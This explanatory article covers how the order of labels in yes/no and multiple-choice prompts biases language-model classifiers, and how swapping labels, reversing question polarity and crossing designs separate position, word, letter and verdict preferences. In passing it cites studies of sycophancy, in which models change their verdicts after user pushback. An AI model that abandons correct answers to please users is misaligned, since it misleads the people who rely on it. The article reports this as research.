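# Position bias in yes/no prompts for language-model classifiers, and swapping the labels to reduce it

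## What is a yes/no classifier, and how can the order of its labels matter?

A yes/no classifier is a language model that classifies a text by answering a yes/no question about it. The user writes the question in ordinary language and does not need to train the model for the task. But language models react to details of a prompt that carry no meaning, such as the order of the two permitted answers. Some models favor the option printed first and others the option printed last, regardless of what the options are. This tendency is called position bias. The usual remedy is to swap the labels, either by asking about each text in both orders or by varying the order from text to text.

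### The prompt and its twin

A complete prompt can be three lines long:

```
Message: "You had better not show your face here again."
Does this message contain a threat?
Answer Yes or No.
```

Its twin differs only in the last line:

```
Message: "You had better not show your face here again."
Does this message contain a threat?
Answer No or Yes.
```

In both prompts, "Yes" is the affirmative label, which classifies the message as a threat, and "No" is the negative label. The first prompt is in yes-first order and the second is in no-first order. The message and the question are the same in both, so a classifier that depended only on them would give the same answer to both prompts.

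Many prompts print the labels as lettered options instead. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), a paper on checking how far a model's probabilities can be trusted, used the options "A. True" and "B. False" and a reversed version with "A. False" and "B. True". The reversal changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 4.0 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 23.2 points in Mistral 7B, both small, old open models. The paper attributes this to a bias toward one letter over the other. However, A is listed first in both versions, so a bias toward the first option would produce the same numbers.

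The order of the labels can matter because of how language models process text, as Li (2025) points out in *Old Experience Helps*. A model works through a prompt in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes its representation of each token from that token and the ones before it. In the yes-first prompt, "Yes" therefore affects how the model processes "No", but not the other way round. In the no-first twin, the roles are reversed. This makes an order effect possible, but it doesn't tell us which position should gain.

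### Two ways to read the answer

The simplest way to get a label is to let the model write its reply and look for one of the two words. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, did this with abstracts of medical articles, asking whether each article belonged in a literature review on a given group of drugs. A few replies fit neither label (one model answered "Maybe"). They counted these as "no" because most articles did not belong, and there were too few to matter, at most 0.03% for any prompt and topic.

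The other readout skips the writing. Before a language model produces a token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the user can look up the probabilities of the two labels at the point where the answer would start. They rarely add up to one, because some probability goes to other openings such as "This" or "Maybe". So the user discards everything else and rescales:

p(yes) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

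*HealthContradict* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting medical documents, uses this formula and takes the label with the higher value as the answer. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) applies it to the letters U and S, for unsafe and safe. When a label can appear as several tokens, such as with and without a capital letter, Proboszcz and Cichosz first add up the probabilities of those tokens.

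Token probabilities distinguish a "Yes" at 0.55 from a "Yes" at 0.99, but the generated word is the same in both cases. Proboszcz and Cichosz compared the two readouts on 15 drug topics with four open models. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, a score between 0 and 1 for how well a classifier ranks the articles that belong to a topic above those that don't. The generated word averaged 0.228 and the token probabilities 0.362. Asking the model to write down a score from 0 to 5 averaged 0.257. Part of the gap arises because the measure evaluates ranking, and a yes/no answer can only sort articles into two groups, with all the articles in each group tied. But users often need a ranking, for example to read the most likely articles first.

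Reading the model's probabilities can reveal an effect of label order that reading only its answer word would miss. If swapping the labels moves p(yes) from 0.95 to 0.60, the model's top choice is "Yes" both times, despite the large change in probability.

Not every service reveals token probabilities. When Proboszcz and Cichosz wrote, GPT-4.1 was the last series for which OpenAI's interface supplied them. Since then, companies have begun to sell answer probabilities directly. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a service for questions with a limited set of possible answers. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) gives an example query that asks whether a photograph of two pelicans contains any mammals. The service returns a probability of 0.0. The user types no labels in such a query, so there is no label order to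 swap.

### Log-odds

Researchers often express the balance between the two labels as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Zero means an even split, positive values favour "yes" and negative values favour "no". With invented figures for the message above:

| Prompt | P("Yes") | P("No") | p(yes) after rescaling | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
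| Yes-first | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| No-first | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.45 | ln 0.82 = −0.20 |

Here the order of two words has moved the log-odds by 1.30 and changed the class from threat to no threat.

Rescaling multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so it doesn't change the log-odds. The log-odds also equal the difference between the two labels' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If L is the log-odds, then p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* uses this form. Log-odds are convenient because a fixed bias toward one label can be represented by adding or subtracting a number.

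### What goes into a "yes"

Using either readout assumes that the label reflects the model's judgment of the text. Huang (2026) argues in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that several influences are mixed together in that one token. Suppose the model answers "Yes" to the yes-first prompt. The message may read as a threat, but a position bias toward the first option could also lead to that answer. So could a word preference, which favors the word "yes" (or "no") wherever the prompt prints it. If the options had been "A. Yes" and "B. No", a letter preference could have contributed too, by favoring one option symbol whatever it stands for. Finally, the model may have a verdict preference, a tendency to affirm the proposition, or to reject it, whatever word or letter expresses that.

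A preference for the word "yes" is easy to confuse with a preference for the verdict it expresses, because people ordinarily use "yes" to affirm. A prompt can separate the two by replacing the words with letters, as in "Choose A if the message contains a threat and B if it does not." If the user also shuffles the letters and the order of the options, and the model still leans toward finding a threat, the word "yes" can't be the cause. Huang separates these influences experimentally by varying the question's wording, the labels and their order independently. "Preference" here means a statistical tendency in the answers, without implying that the model wants anything.

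The wording of the question can also make it unclear which judgment a label expresses. After "Doesn't this message contain a threat?", a "no" might mean that there is no threat, or it might reject the doubt in the question and mean that there is one. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) had eight models judge short moral stories in six languages, answering with a sentence that began with yes or no. They classified each reply twice, using a fixed rule for the opening word and another language model for the full sentence. The two classifications differed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions, partly because the second model made errors, and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions. A yes/no classifier should therefore ask its question in the positive before the order of its labels is considered.

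### Where people use these classifiers, and what a tilt does

One large use of yes/no classifiers is text annotation. Social scientists have models label thousands of documents and then run statistics on the labels, as they once did with labels from student coders. Classifiers are also used to screen content. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a family of models that check prompts and replies for harmful material by producing "Yes" or "No", with a user-set cutoff on the probability of risk. The document warns against departing from the prescribed format, so swapping the labels carries some risk with a model trained for one fixed prompt. Developers also use models to grade the output of other models as pass or fail.

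Many of these decisions come from one quick answer with no written reasoning, because someone with ten million messages to screen will usually choose the cheaper option. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on 87 tasks that involve judging a given input, such as phishing detection and moderation. Jev, a model built to return probabilities directly, got 72.6% right at about five cents per thousand requests. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, got 81.1% right but cost roughly 70 times as much as a fast general-purpose model.

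When a model classifies many texts, position bias does more harm than random error. Random errors go in both directions and partly cancel in a total, but a bias toward "yes" pushes every text the same way, and collecting more texts doesn't reduce it. If a forum has 200 clear threats and 500 doubtful messages, and position bias decides all the doubtful ones, the model will count 700 threats with one label order and 200 with the other.

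The bias also distorts comparisons, though less predictably. When the same prompt runs on two collections, the bias cancels out if both have the same share of doubtful texts. But if a second forum also has 200 clear threats and only 50 doubtful messages, one label order counts 700 threats in the first forum and 250 in the second, while the other counts 200 in each. The first forum would appear nearly three times as threatening only because of the order of two words. Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because each model has its own mixture of biases. Huang concludes that no fixed discount can correct a score from a single form of the question, and that rankings based on one form partly reflect each model's biases.

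A cutoff doesn't protect against position bias. If position adds 0.65 to the log-odds of every text, a cutoff of 0.5 flags any text that would otherwise score above 0.34.

Li had three sizes of Llama 3.1 sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then changed which letter went with which option, reordered the lettered lines, or negated the question. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, with fewer changes in the larger models. This range is only a loose guide for yes/no prompts, since the task had three options and negating the question tests more than order.

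### The precedent in opinion polls

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before language models existed. They call it a response-order effect when an answer's place in the list changes how often people choose it. A shift toward the first options is a primacy effect, and a shift toward the last is a recency effect.

The largest study of questions with two answers is *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007). They gathered 548 experiments, averaging 853 respondents each, from 149 telephone surveys that Gallup ran in the United States between 1995 and 2000. In each experiment, a random half of the respondents heard the two choices in one order and the other half heard them reversed. Most questions were about politics, such as whether President Clinton was trustworthy or dangerous. They measured the order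 effect as the percentage who chose an option when it came last minus the percentage who chose it when it came first.

The last option gained 2.19 percentage points on average, so a pollster who used only one order would have been about one point away from the average of the two orders. There was a statistically significant recency effect in 19.2% of the experiments and a significant primacy effect in 1.8%, while most had no significant effect. Shifts were larger for harder questions, for options phrased as whole sentences, and for questions late in the interview. The average shift was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 among those with at least some college.

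Holbrook and colleagues attribute the pattern to satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. A satisficing respondent looks for reasons to accept the option they are considering and stops once it seems acceptable. Over the telephone, the second option interrupts any thinking about the first, so respondents tend to be considering the last option they heard.

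Li applies the idea to language models, which may default to frequent patterns when a text provides little information. This explanation seems to me to stretch the idea too far.

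## How can the pull of position be told apart from a preference for a word, a letter or a verdict?

When a classifier answers "No" to the yes-first prompt about the threatening message, a bias toward the last position, a preference for the word "no" or a preference for the negative verdict could each have contributed. Repeating the prompt can't separate these causes, because "no" is always listed last and always means the negative verdict.

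Swapping the labels changes only their position. If a model answers "No" when "Yes" is listed first, the no-first version keeps the same word and verdict but puts "No" first. If the answer changes to "Yes", and would not have changed had the original prompt been repeated, the order made the difference. If the model answers "No" again, several explanations remain. The message may not read as a threat, the model may favor the word "no" or favor rejecting propositions, or its position bias may be too weak to change this particular answer.

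Lettered options can be swapped in two ways. The user can keep "A" on the first line and exchange what the letters stand for, or move whole lines so that "B. No" comes before "A. Yes". With the first method, an answer that moves down the page also gets a new letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), a test of what models know about teaching, used this method to move the correct answer through positions A to D. Some models avoided D, but the paper notes that its method can't show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last line.

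### Reversing the question as well as the order

To tell these effects apart, Huang tested every combination of several prompt features, which experimenters call crossing. The prompts used 20 moral dilemmas on topics such as lifeboats, ransoms and assisted suicide. Nineteen came word for word from a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found a yes–no bias in language models but not in people. Huang gave the dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. About nine in ten of the 1,353,104 requests forced a choice between two answers, and the rest asked for a rating or a free reply.

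The basic pair of prompts differs in one word. After the story, one prompt asks "Do you APPROVE" of the action and the other asks "Do you OPPOSE" it, and both demand a yes or a no. This is a polarity reversal: "yes" now expresses the opposite judgment. Huang printed the labels in both orders for each question, which makes four prompts. Here is the answer that each influence would produce if it acted alone:

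| Question | Printed order | Judgment in favor of the action | Pull toward the last option | Pull toward the word "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve? | yes, no | yes | no | no |
| Approve? | no, yes | yes | yes | no |
| Oppose? | yes, no | no | no | no |
| Oppose? | no, yes | no | yes | no |

The three influences produce three different patterns, so averaging the answers in different ways can separate them. For each printed order, first compute

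d = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1

A model has a d of zero if it treats approving and opposing as opposites, whatever its verdict on the action, or if it answers at random. Always answering "no" gives a d of −1, and always answering "yes" gives +1.

Most evaluations print "yes" first and never try the other order, so Huang calls d in the yes-first order the apparent bias. It splits into two parts:

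position term = ½ (d_yes-first − d_no-first)

word term = ½ (d_yes-first + d_no-first)

The position and word terms add up to d_yes-first by algebra, so the split is exact for any model and data. A negative position term means a pull toward the option printed last, and a negative word term means a pull toward "no".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias in the study. Its d was −0.908 in the yes-first order and −0.484 in the no-first order. The position term is therefore ½ (−0.908 + 0.484) = −0.212, and the word term is ½ (−0.908 − 0.484) = −0.696. The model said "yes" to about 5% of the yes-first questions and 26% of the no-first questions, whereas a consistent respondent would say "yes" to half of each. Averaging over the two orders would cancel the position term but leave the word term unchanged.

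### Letters instead of words

The word term still combines word preference with verdict preference, because "yes" affirms the question whether it asks about approving or opposing.

Huang separated them by having the models answer yes or no with the letter "A" or "B". This second crossing varies the verb, the letter that stands for yes, and the printed order, which makes eight prompts. Across the eight, each letter means "yes" half the time and each verdict comes first half the time, so letter preference and position bias cancel in the average. The average therefore measures the verdict preference. It is zero if the model affirms half the questions, +1 if it affirms them all, and −1 if it rejects them all. Other averages of the same eight answers give the letter preference and the position bias.

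These are the results for the eight models that Huang could run with reasoning turned off:

| Model | Apparent bias | Position term | Word term | Verdict preference (A/B labels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.908 | −0.212 | −0.696 | +0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.736 | −0.332 | −0.404 | +0.035 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.318 | −0.094 | −0.225 | +0.054 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.273 | −0.127 | −0.146 | −0.012 |
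| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.068 | −0.039 | +0.107 | +0.260 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.011 | −0.023 | +0.034 | +0.102 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.012 | +0.005 | +0.007 | +0.222 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.079 | −0.049 | −0.030 | +0.424 |

In the first four models, the lean toward "no" is a preference for the word. When they answered the same questions with letters, they rejected about as often as they affirmed. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence for an older generation of models, which leaned toward "no" whether the word meant agreement or disagreement.

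This comparison also addresses the objection that approving and opposing are not perfect opposites, so a model that is undecided about a dilemma could sensibly answer "no" to both questions. Such a model should also reject both when it answers with letters, and Sonnet 4.5 did not.

Huang also tried twelve other label pairs, including numerals, symbols and the words for yes and no in other languages. On average the pull was stronger for labels closer to real yes/no words, though models varied. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no preference between "1" and "2" (−0.05), but it leaned toward the negative label with the Chinese words for yes and no (−0.24) and with "I do" and "I do not" (−0.39).

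GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite pattern to Sonnet 4.5. With yes/no labels, its apparent bias is small and the 95% interval includes zero, so an evaluator would probably conclude that it has no problem. With letters, it affirmed about 71% of the questions. Half the questions asked about approving and half about opposing, so it must often have affirmed both. Luna may have the same verdict preference in the yes/no format, where a pull toward the word "no" of about −0.45 hides it. That assumes the verdict preference stays the same when the labels change, which isn't true of every model. Sonnet 5's was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numerals, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

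Luna's verdict preference stayed positive when only the labels changed. Across five label pairs and three levels of reasoning, Huang's fifteen estimates all fell between +0.16 and +0.42. The preference was much less stable in a follow-up that replaced the approve/oppose pair with two fully rewritten questions about complementary actions, along the lines of "Should the captain throw someone overboard?" and "Should the captain keep everyone aboard?" With letters, it fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and a pull toward "no" of −0.29 appeared in the yes/no format. Sonnet 4.5's word term strengthened from −0.70 to −0.85.

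The instruction may be part of the problem, because it explains the letters using the words "yes" and "no". A pull toward whichever letter appears beside "yes" would look the same as a verdict preference. I would therefore treat the +0.42 as a property of Luna with this kind of prompt, not as a general tendency to agree.

### What balancing removes and what an audit can detect

Researchers use the same sets of prompts for balancing, to get a better estimate of the model's judgment, and for auditing, to find out whether a bias exists. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

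Huang estimates the judgment from the difference between P(yes to "approve") and P(yes to "oppose"), averaged over both orders. If a preference for "no" lowers both probabilities by 0.2, the difference doesn't change, so the bias cancels even if nobody has detected it. Luna's verdict preference cancels too.

Balancing removes the lean toward either answer, but it can't recover information that the bias has wiped out. For Sonnet 4.5 in the yes-first order, the two probabilities add up to only 0.09 on average, so the average difference between them can't exceed 0.09, however clear the model's view of the dilemma. The balanced estimate therefore reflects very little of the model's judgment.

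An audit that changes one feature of the prompt can only detect influences that depend on that feature. Swapping the labels can reveal a position bias but not a preference for the word "no", which favors the same answer in both orders. Reversing the question's polarity in both orders reveals the combined effect of the word and verdict preferences, which can be zero if the two oppose each other.

An audit that finds no bias applies only to the answer format it tested. If a team tested Luna with "yes" and "no", found no bias, and then switched to A and B because single letters are easier to process, it could add a bias that its audit could not have found. If the team had balanced its questions in both formats, its estimates would have been largely safe either way.

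### How far Huang's results reach

The paper's conclusion changed between versions. In the original title, from July 2026, Huang attributed the yes–no bias to the order and wording of the answers and ruled out a change in moral judgment. The yes/no tests in that version covered seven configurations of five frontier models, and Huang reported a verdict preference of about zero for every one. He found clear verdict preferences only in two small open models, NVIDIA's Nemotron (+0.26 with letters) and a Qwen model (+0.29 with the Chinese words for yes and no).

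The general claim no longer held once the revised version added GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 5. It still holds for the original seven configurations, whose verdict preferences with letters are all within 0.06 of zero in the new data. The first version's narrower claim, that frontier models are not drawn toward rejecting, also still holds. All the large verdict preferences in the revised version are toward affirming, and the most negative of the 23 values with letters is −0.09.

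The numbers may not apply to text classifiers, because the questions are about contested moral dilemmas, while many classification tasks have a right answer that most people would agree on. Each contrast also uses at most 18 dilemmas, because Huang left two about veterinary care out of the main analysis after several models refused to answer them. In simulations, the study's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. This shortfall matters little for a result as large as Sonnet 4.5's, but it matters for values near zero.

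Huang tested whether the choice of dilemmas mattered by giving Haiku 4.5 ten new ones, half of them about AI. The position term was −0.32, compared with −0.33 on the original set, and the word term was −0.49, compared with −0.40. The averages carried over fairly well, at least for one model and questions of the same kind.

Missing answers are a bigger problem for the worked example above. The analysis uses only sets in which every prompt got a usable answer, and for Sonnet 4.5 that was just 42.6% of the planned yes/no sets. Sonnet 4.5's result with letters covers only 11 dilemmas.

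The biases can also change under the same model name. Between June and August 2026, one measure of the order effect in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the contrast between approve and oppose questions in the yes-first order stayed at −0.273. The data don't show what changed on the provider's side, and the halving was measured on only 11 groups of matched prompts. But old measurements are probably worth repeating.

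### The "(B)" case

An older example shows how easily a letter preference can be mistaken for something else. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) wanted to use a small model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, to classify 10,000 snippets of film reviews, half positive and half negative. The prompt offered the choices "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", and ended with an opening parenthesis so that the next token would be a letter.

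The model classified 100% of the positive snippets correctly but only 15% of the negative ones, because it answered "(B) Positive" to almost everything. Papadatos and Freedman first suspected either a preference for positive answers or a recency effect, since "(B) Positive" was also the option listed last.

They then swapped the meanings of the letters, so that the choices read "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative". The model now leaned toward "(B) Negative", which ruled out a preference for positive answers as the main cause. This looked like good evidence for recency, and anyone who stopped there would have reported a position bias.

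A third experiment printed the "(B)" line above the "(A)" line, once with each assignment of meanings. If recency had been the cause, the model should have switched to "(A)". Instead it kept choosing "(B)", which was now the first option. The arrangements and results were:

| First line | Last line | Model leaned toward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (A) Negative | (B) Positive | (B) Positive |
| (A) Positive | (B) Negative | (B) Negative |
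| (B) Positive | (A) Negative | (B) Positive |
| (B) Negative | (A) Positive | (B) Negative |

Only a preference for the letter explains all four rows. The model was also less confident when "(B)" came first, which Papadatos and Freedman attribute to the odd layout.

*Your LLM Judge may be biased* gives no firm explanation for the preference. A former tutor, commenting on it, suggested that the model had picked up the habit of favoring a letter from people who write tests, and recalled a state mathematics test on which 38% of the correct answers were B. This is a reasonable guess, although it relies on one person's memory of one test.

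As a remedy, Papadatos and Freedman replaced the letters A and B with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". Accuracy became 75% on positive snippets and 96% on negative ones. The two kinds were equally common, so overall accuracy rose from 57.5% to 85.5%. They kept the new labels for a training set in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), their later paper on models that flatter their users.

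They concluded that the relabeling seemed to have removed the bias. It clearly removed most of the bias, but the classifications now lean toward negative. The original prompt classified 92.5% of all snippets as positive and the new one 39.5%, when the correct share was 50%. "(N) Negative" was also the last option, and they reported no test with the order reversed, so the remaining lean could come from the position, the letter N, the word "negative", or a real difficulty in recognizing praise.

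### A-bias and first-choice bias

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, separated the effect of the letter from that of position on a larger scale. They gave 43 language models 25 questions on topics such as health insurance and employment from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly questionnaire. They defined A-bias as the probability of choosing the answer labeled A, averaged over different orders of the answers, minus the probability expected by chance. With two answers, a model that chooses A 70% of the time has an A-bias of 0.20.

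All the models had a substantial A-bias, but the first experiment kept the letters in alphabetical order, so the measure also included any preference for the first option.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested several families of open models, such as GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, and shuffled the letters and the order of the answers separately. A question with the answers "Male" and "Female" could appear in four ways, including "B. Male" above "A. Female". For each question, they collected 3,000 responses to randomly arranged versions. They averaged the probability of the answer labeled A and, separately, the probability of the answer printed first.

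Most models showed both a bias toward the letter A and a position bias on most questions. The letter bias was usually stronger, particularly in models with fewer than a few billion parameters. Both tended to be weaker in larger models, but the position bias shrank more. If A had always been on the first line, much of the letter bias would have been mistaken for position bias.

They suspected that A was popular because "A" is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which is an even more common first word. The small models then favored I over A, as expected. This can't be the full explanation, though, because it doesn't account for Llama 2 favoring "(B)". Letter preferences also differ among newer models. In Huang's study, Opus 5 without reasoning leaned toward B by 0.32, and GPT-5.5 leaned slightly toward A, by 0.06.

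The last experiment in this series used letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N. The letter preference became somewhat less widespread, but the position bias became considerably stronger. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take this to mean that models rely more on position when no label provides a strong signal.

Huang's results are less uniform. When letters replaced "yes" and "no", the position term grew in magnitude from −0.04 to −0.22 in Sonnet 5 but shrank from −0.33 to −0.15 in Haiku 4.5, with both models run without reasoning. Anyone who changes the labels to remove a word or letter preference therefore needs to measure the position bias again.

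## How large is the effect of label order, and which position does it favour?

In an early study of label order in classification, *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on TACRED, a dataset for naming the relation between two people or things in a sentence, such as employee and employer. They listed all 42 possible labels in the prompt and shuffled the list before every prediction, so a classifier that ignored the order would pick from each position about equally often. ChatGPT picked labels near the top more often, and its label for a given sentence could change when only the order changed.

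A bias toward the top of a list of 42 labels may not carry over to a list of two. Not all models favour the top, either. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) notes that later research suggests both primacy and recency effects in language models.

Studies measure the effect in different units, which makes them hard to compare. For two options, a convenient measure is the gain from being first, which is how many percentage points more often a model chooses an option when the prompt lists it first than when it lists it last. A negative gain means the model favours the last option. Huang's position term is the same quantity for the word "yes", averaged over the approve and oppose questions.

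### Tests that print "yes" and "no"

By this measure, seven of the eight models that Huang ran without reasoning leaned toward the last label, by up to 33 points.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, checked label order as part of a study of how models react when a user disputes their answer. Each test replayed a short conversation with a question, the model's earlier answer, sometimes a line of user pushback, and a request to answer again. The questions came from 240 first-person accounts of everyday actions, such as pouring water on an open wound to clean it. The model had to judge whether the action was morally wrong or acceptable.

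Huang and Zhang asked for the second answer in three formats, and used both printed orders in each:

- In the yes/no format, the prompt asked whether the action was wrong, or whether it was acceptable.
- In the forced-choice format, the prompt listed the two verdicts beside letters.
- In open restatement, the model wrote a free reply that ended with "FINAL: wrong" or "FINAL: acceptable".

The 95% interval for the difference between the two label orders excluded zero in 20 of 90 combinations of model and test condition, when chance alone would produce four or five. Most of the 20 came from GPT-5-mini. With yes/no prompts, label order shifted its answers by up to 23.3 points toward the label printed last. With forced choice, the shift toward the last option reached 12.9 points. With open restatement, the shift was toward the first option, by up to 15.8 points.

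Most of the other models showed little or no effect from label order. For GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning can't be switched off, the audit's checks on order all gave exactly zero. But Astra changed its original answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays, so there were almost no changes in which an order effect could appear.

In these results, the model was answering a second time, with its earlier verdict already in the conversation, and in many replays a user had just objected to that verdict. A classifier usually sees each text fresh, so GPT-5-mini's 23.3 points may be a poor guide to how it would sort messages into threats and non-threats. Huang also led both studies, and both used moral questions. The studies are good evidence that label order can matter a lot in a yes/no prompt, but weaker evidence of how much it matters in ordinary classification.

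### Tests with other options

Much of the evidence that models favour the first option comes from older models. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on judgments of similarity. In one task, the prompt showed a set of five countries and asked which of two other sets was more like it. They tested every combination of the order of the two sets, their labels, the framing of the question, and whether the model had to justify its answer.

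*No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), Columbia Business School's press release on the study, reports that the models chose the first option 63% of the time over 5,447 prompts. In a simpler version with 64,800 trials, they chose it 64.29% of the time. If each option came first equally often, the models chose an option 26 and 29 points more often, respectively, when it was listed first than when it was listed second. In the telephone polls that Holbrook and colleagues analysed, the average shift was about 2 points towards the later option.

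The letters had an even stronger effect than the order. The models preferred the option labeled B to the one labeled C 74% of the time, a gap of 48 points. Since the experiment varied letters and order separately, the preference for B can't explain the preference for the first option.

Telling the models that order didn't matter barely helped. Combining the answers from many randomized versions of the prompt brought the first option's share down to 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama. Position therefore no longer favored either option on average, though the judgments could still be wrong.

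The press release goes too far in concluding that ChatGPT and other language models have an overwhelming bias toward the first answer. GPT-5-mini, also an OpenAI model, favoured the last option in two of Huang and Zhang's three formats. The task also matters, because order has more influence when a model is uncertain, and whether one set of countries resembles another often has no clear answer.

The effect was far smaller in the models' first answers in Huang and Zhang's study, before any pushback. On average, the first option gained 2.1 points (95% interval 1.6 to 2.6). The prompt asked whether the action was "morally wrong or morally acceptable", without the words "yes" and "no". Each model judged each account 21 times in one order and 12 times in the other.

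The effect was uneven across model-account pairs. In 82.7% of them, all 33 answers were the same, so order had no visible effect. If the remaining 17.3% accounted for the whole 2.1-point average gain, their own average gain was about 12 points. Order can therefore have a substantial effect on texts that a model answers inconsistently, even when the overall effect is small.

The models also gave the same verdict on every draw 8.7 percentage points more often when the prompt listed their usual verdict first. If a researcher repeats a prompt in only one order and treats agreement as a sign of confidence, that measure will partly reflect the order.

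Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, ran a smaller check for management researchers who use models to label documents. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini which of two clothing businesses, described in the prompt as "A" and "B", was more likely to succeed. They ran the prompt 20 times, swapped the two descriptions, and ran it 20 more times.

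All three models were somewhat sensitive to order, GPT-4o-mini the least. Camuffo and colleagues plot the results without giving effect sizes. They also tested only one pair of descriptions, and each description's letter changed with its position, so a preference for one letter could have produced the same shift. The results are a reasonable warning to check for order effects, but we can't use them to estimate how large those effects usually are.

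### Reversed rating scales

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 200 sentences from movie reviews. After seeing 25 labeled examples, the models rated each sentence from 1 to 5. In one version of the prompt, 1 meant "very negative" and 5 meant "very positive". The other version reversed the meanings in both the instructions and the examples.

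Wang, Zhou and colleagues first set the models to always choose the most probable answer. Reversing the scale changed the class of some sentences for every model, from 8.5% of sentences for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. They attribute all these changes to the reversal, because a model with this setting should give the same answer to the same prompt.

Commercial models don't always give the same output when a prompt is repeated. When Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same question 100 times, its probability for one of the two answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range persisted with randomness set to zero. Some of the answers that flipped after the labels were reversed could therefore have flipped without the reversal.

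A second experiment deals with this problem by measuring how often the answer changes when the prompt doesn't. Here the models ran with some randomness, as they often do in practice:

| Model | Flips when the same prompt runs twice | Flips when the scale is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% |
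| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% |

The difference is statistically significant for the first six models. For the last four, reversing the label order may still have an effect, but 200 sentences are too few to distinguish it from ordinary variation between runs. A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often answers change when the same prompt is run again. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest flip rate in the table, but rerunning the same prompt changes three quarters as many of its answers.

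Even the excess over ordinary variation may not be position bias. Reversing the scale changes what the numbers 1 to 5 mean but not the order in which they are printed. People usually give the best rating the highest number, so a model that follows this convention will misread the reversed scale even if it does not favour any position. In a follow-up with the small model Qwen3-8B, removing the list of what each number meant raised the flip rate by 48.8 points, which fits this explanation.

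Replacing the numbers with words raised the flip rate by 59.5 points, but that increase may not apply to a yes/no label swap, which leaves the meanings of the words alone. If a reversal makes "very negative" stand for a glowing review, a model that answers correctly in plain English counts as having flipped. Reducing the number of classes from five to two lowered Qwen3-8B's flip rate by 17.3 points. For both reasons, the percentages in the table probably overstate what a yes/no classifier would show. They also don't show which position gained, since a flip rate only counts changes.

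### Why accuracy can miss the effect

Some researchers reverse the options, find about the same score, and conclude that order hardly matters. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had a model write a short argument for a given position on a debate topic. They then gave the argument to the same model in a separate call, and it chose the position the argument expressed, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". Their score was the average probability that the model chose the original position.

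GPT-4o-mini scored 0.570 with the five options in their usual order and 0.584 with the order reversed. Averaging the readings from five shuffled orders gave 0.569. The difference of 0.014 between the first two scores is small, given that the first had a standard error of 0.009. Order wasn't the main reason the model misread positions. A more common error was to read a moderate position as an extreme one, which reordering the options would not fix.

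A stable score doesn't rule out a position bias. Because the test used all five positions equally often, the average could stay almost the same even if a bias toward the first option helped the model recognize "Agree strongly" in one order and "Disagree strongly" in the other.

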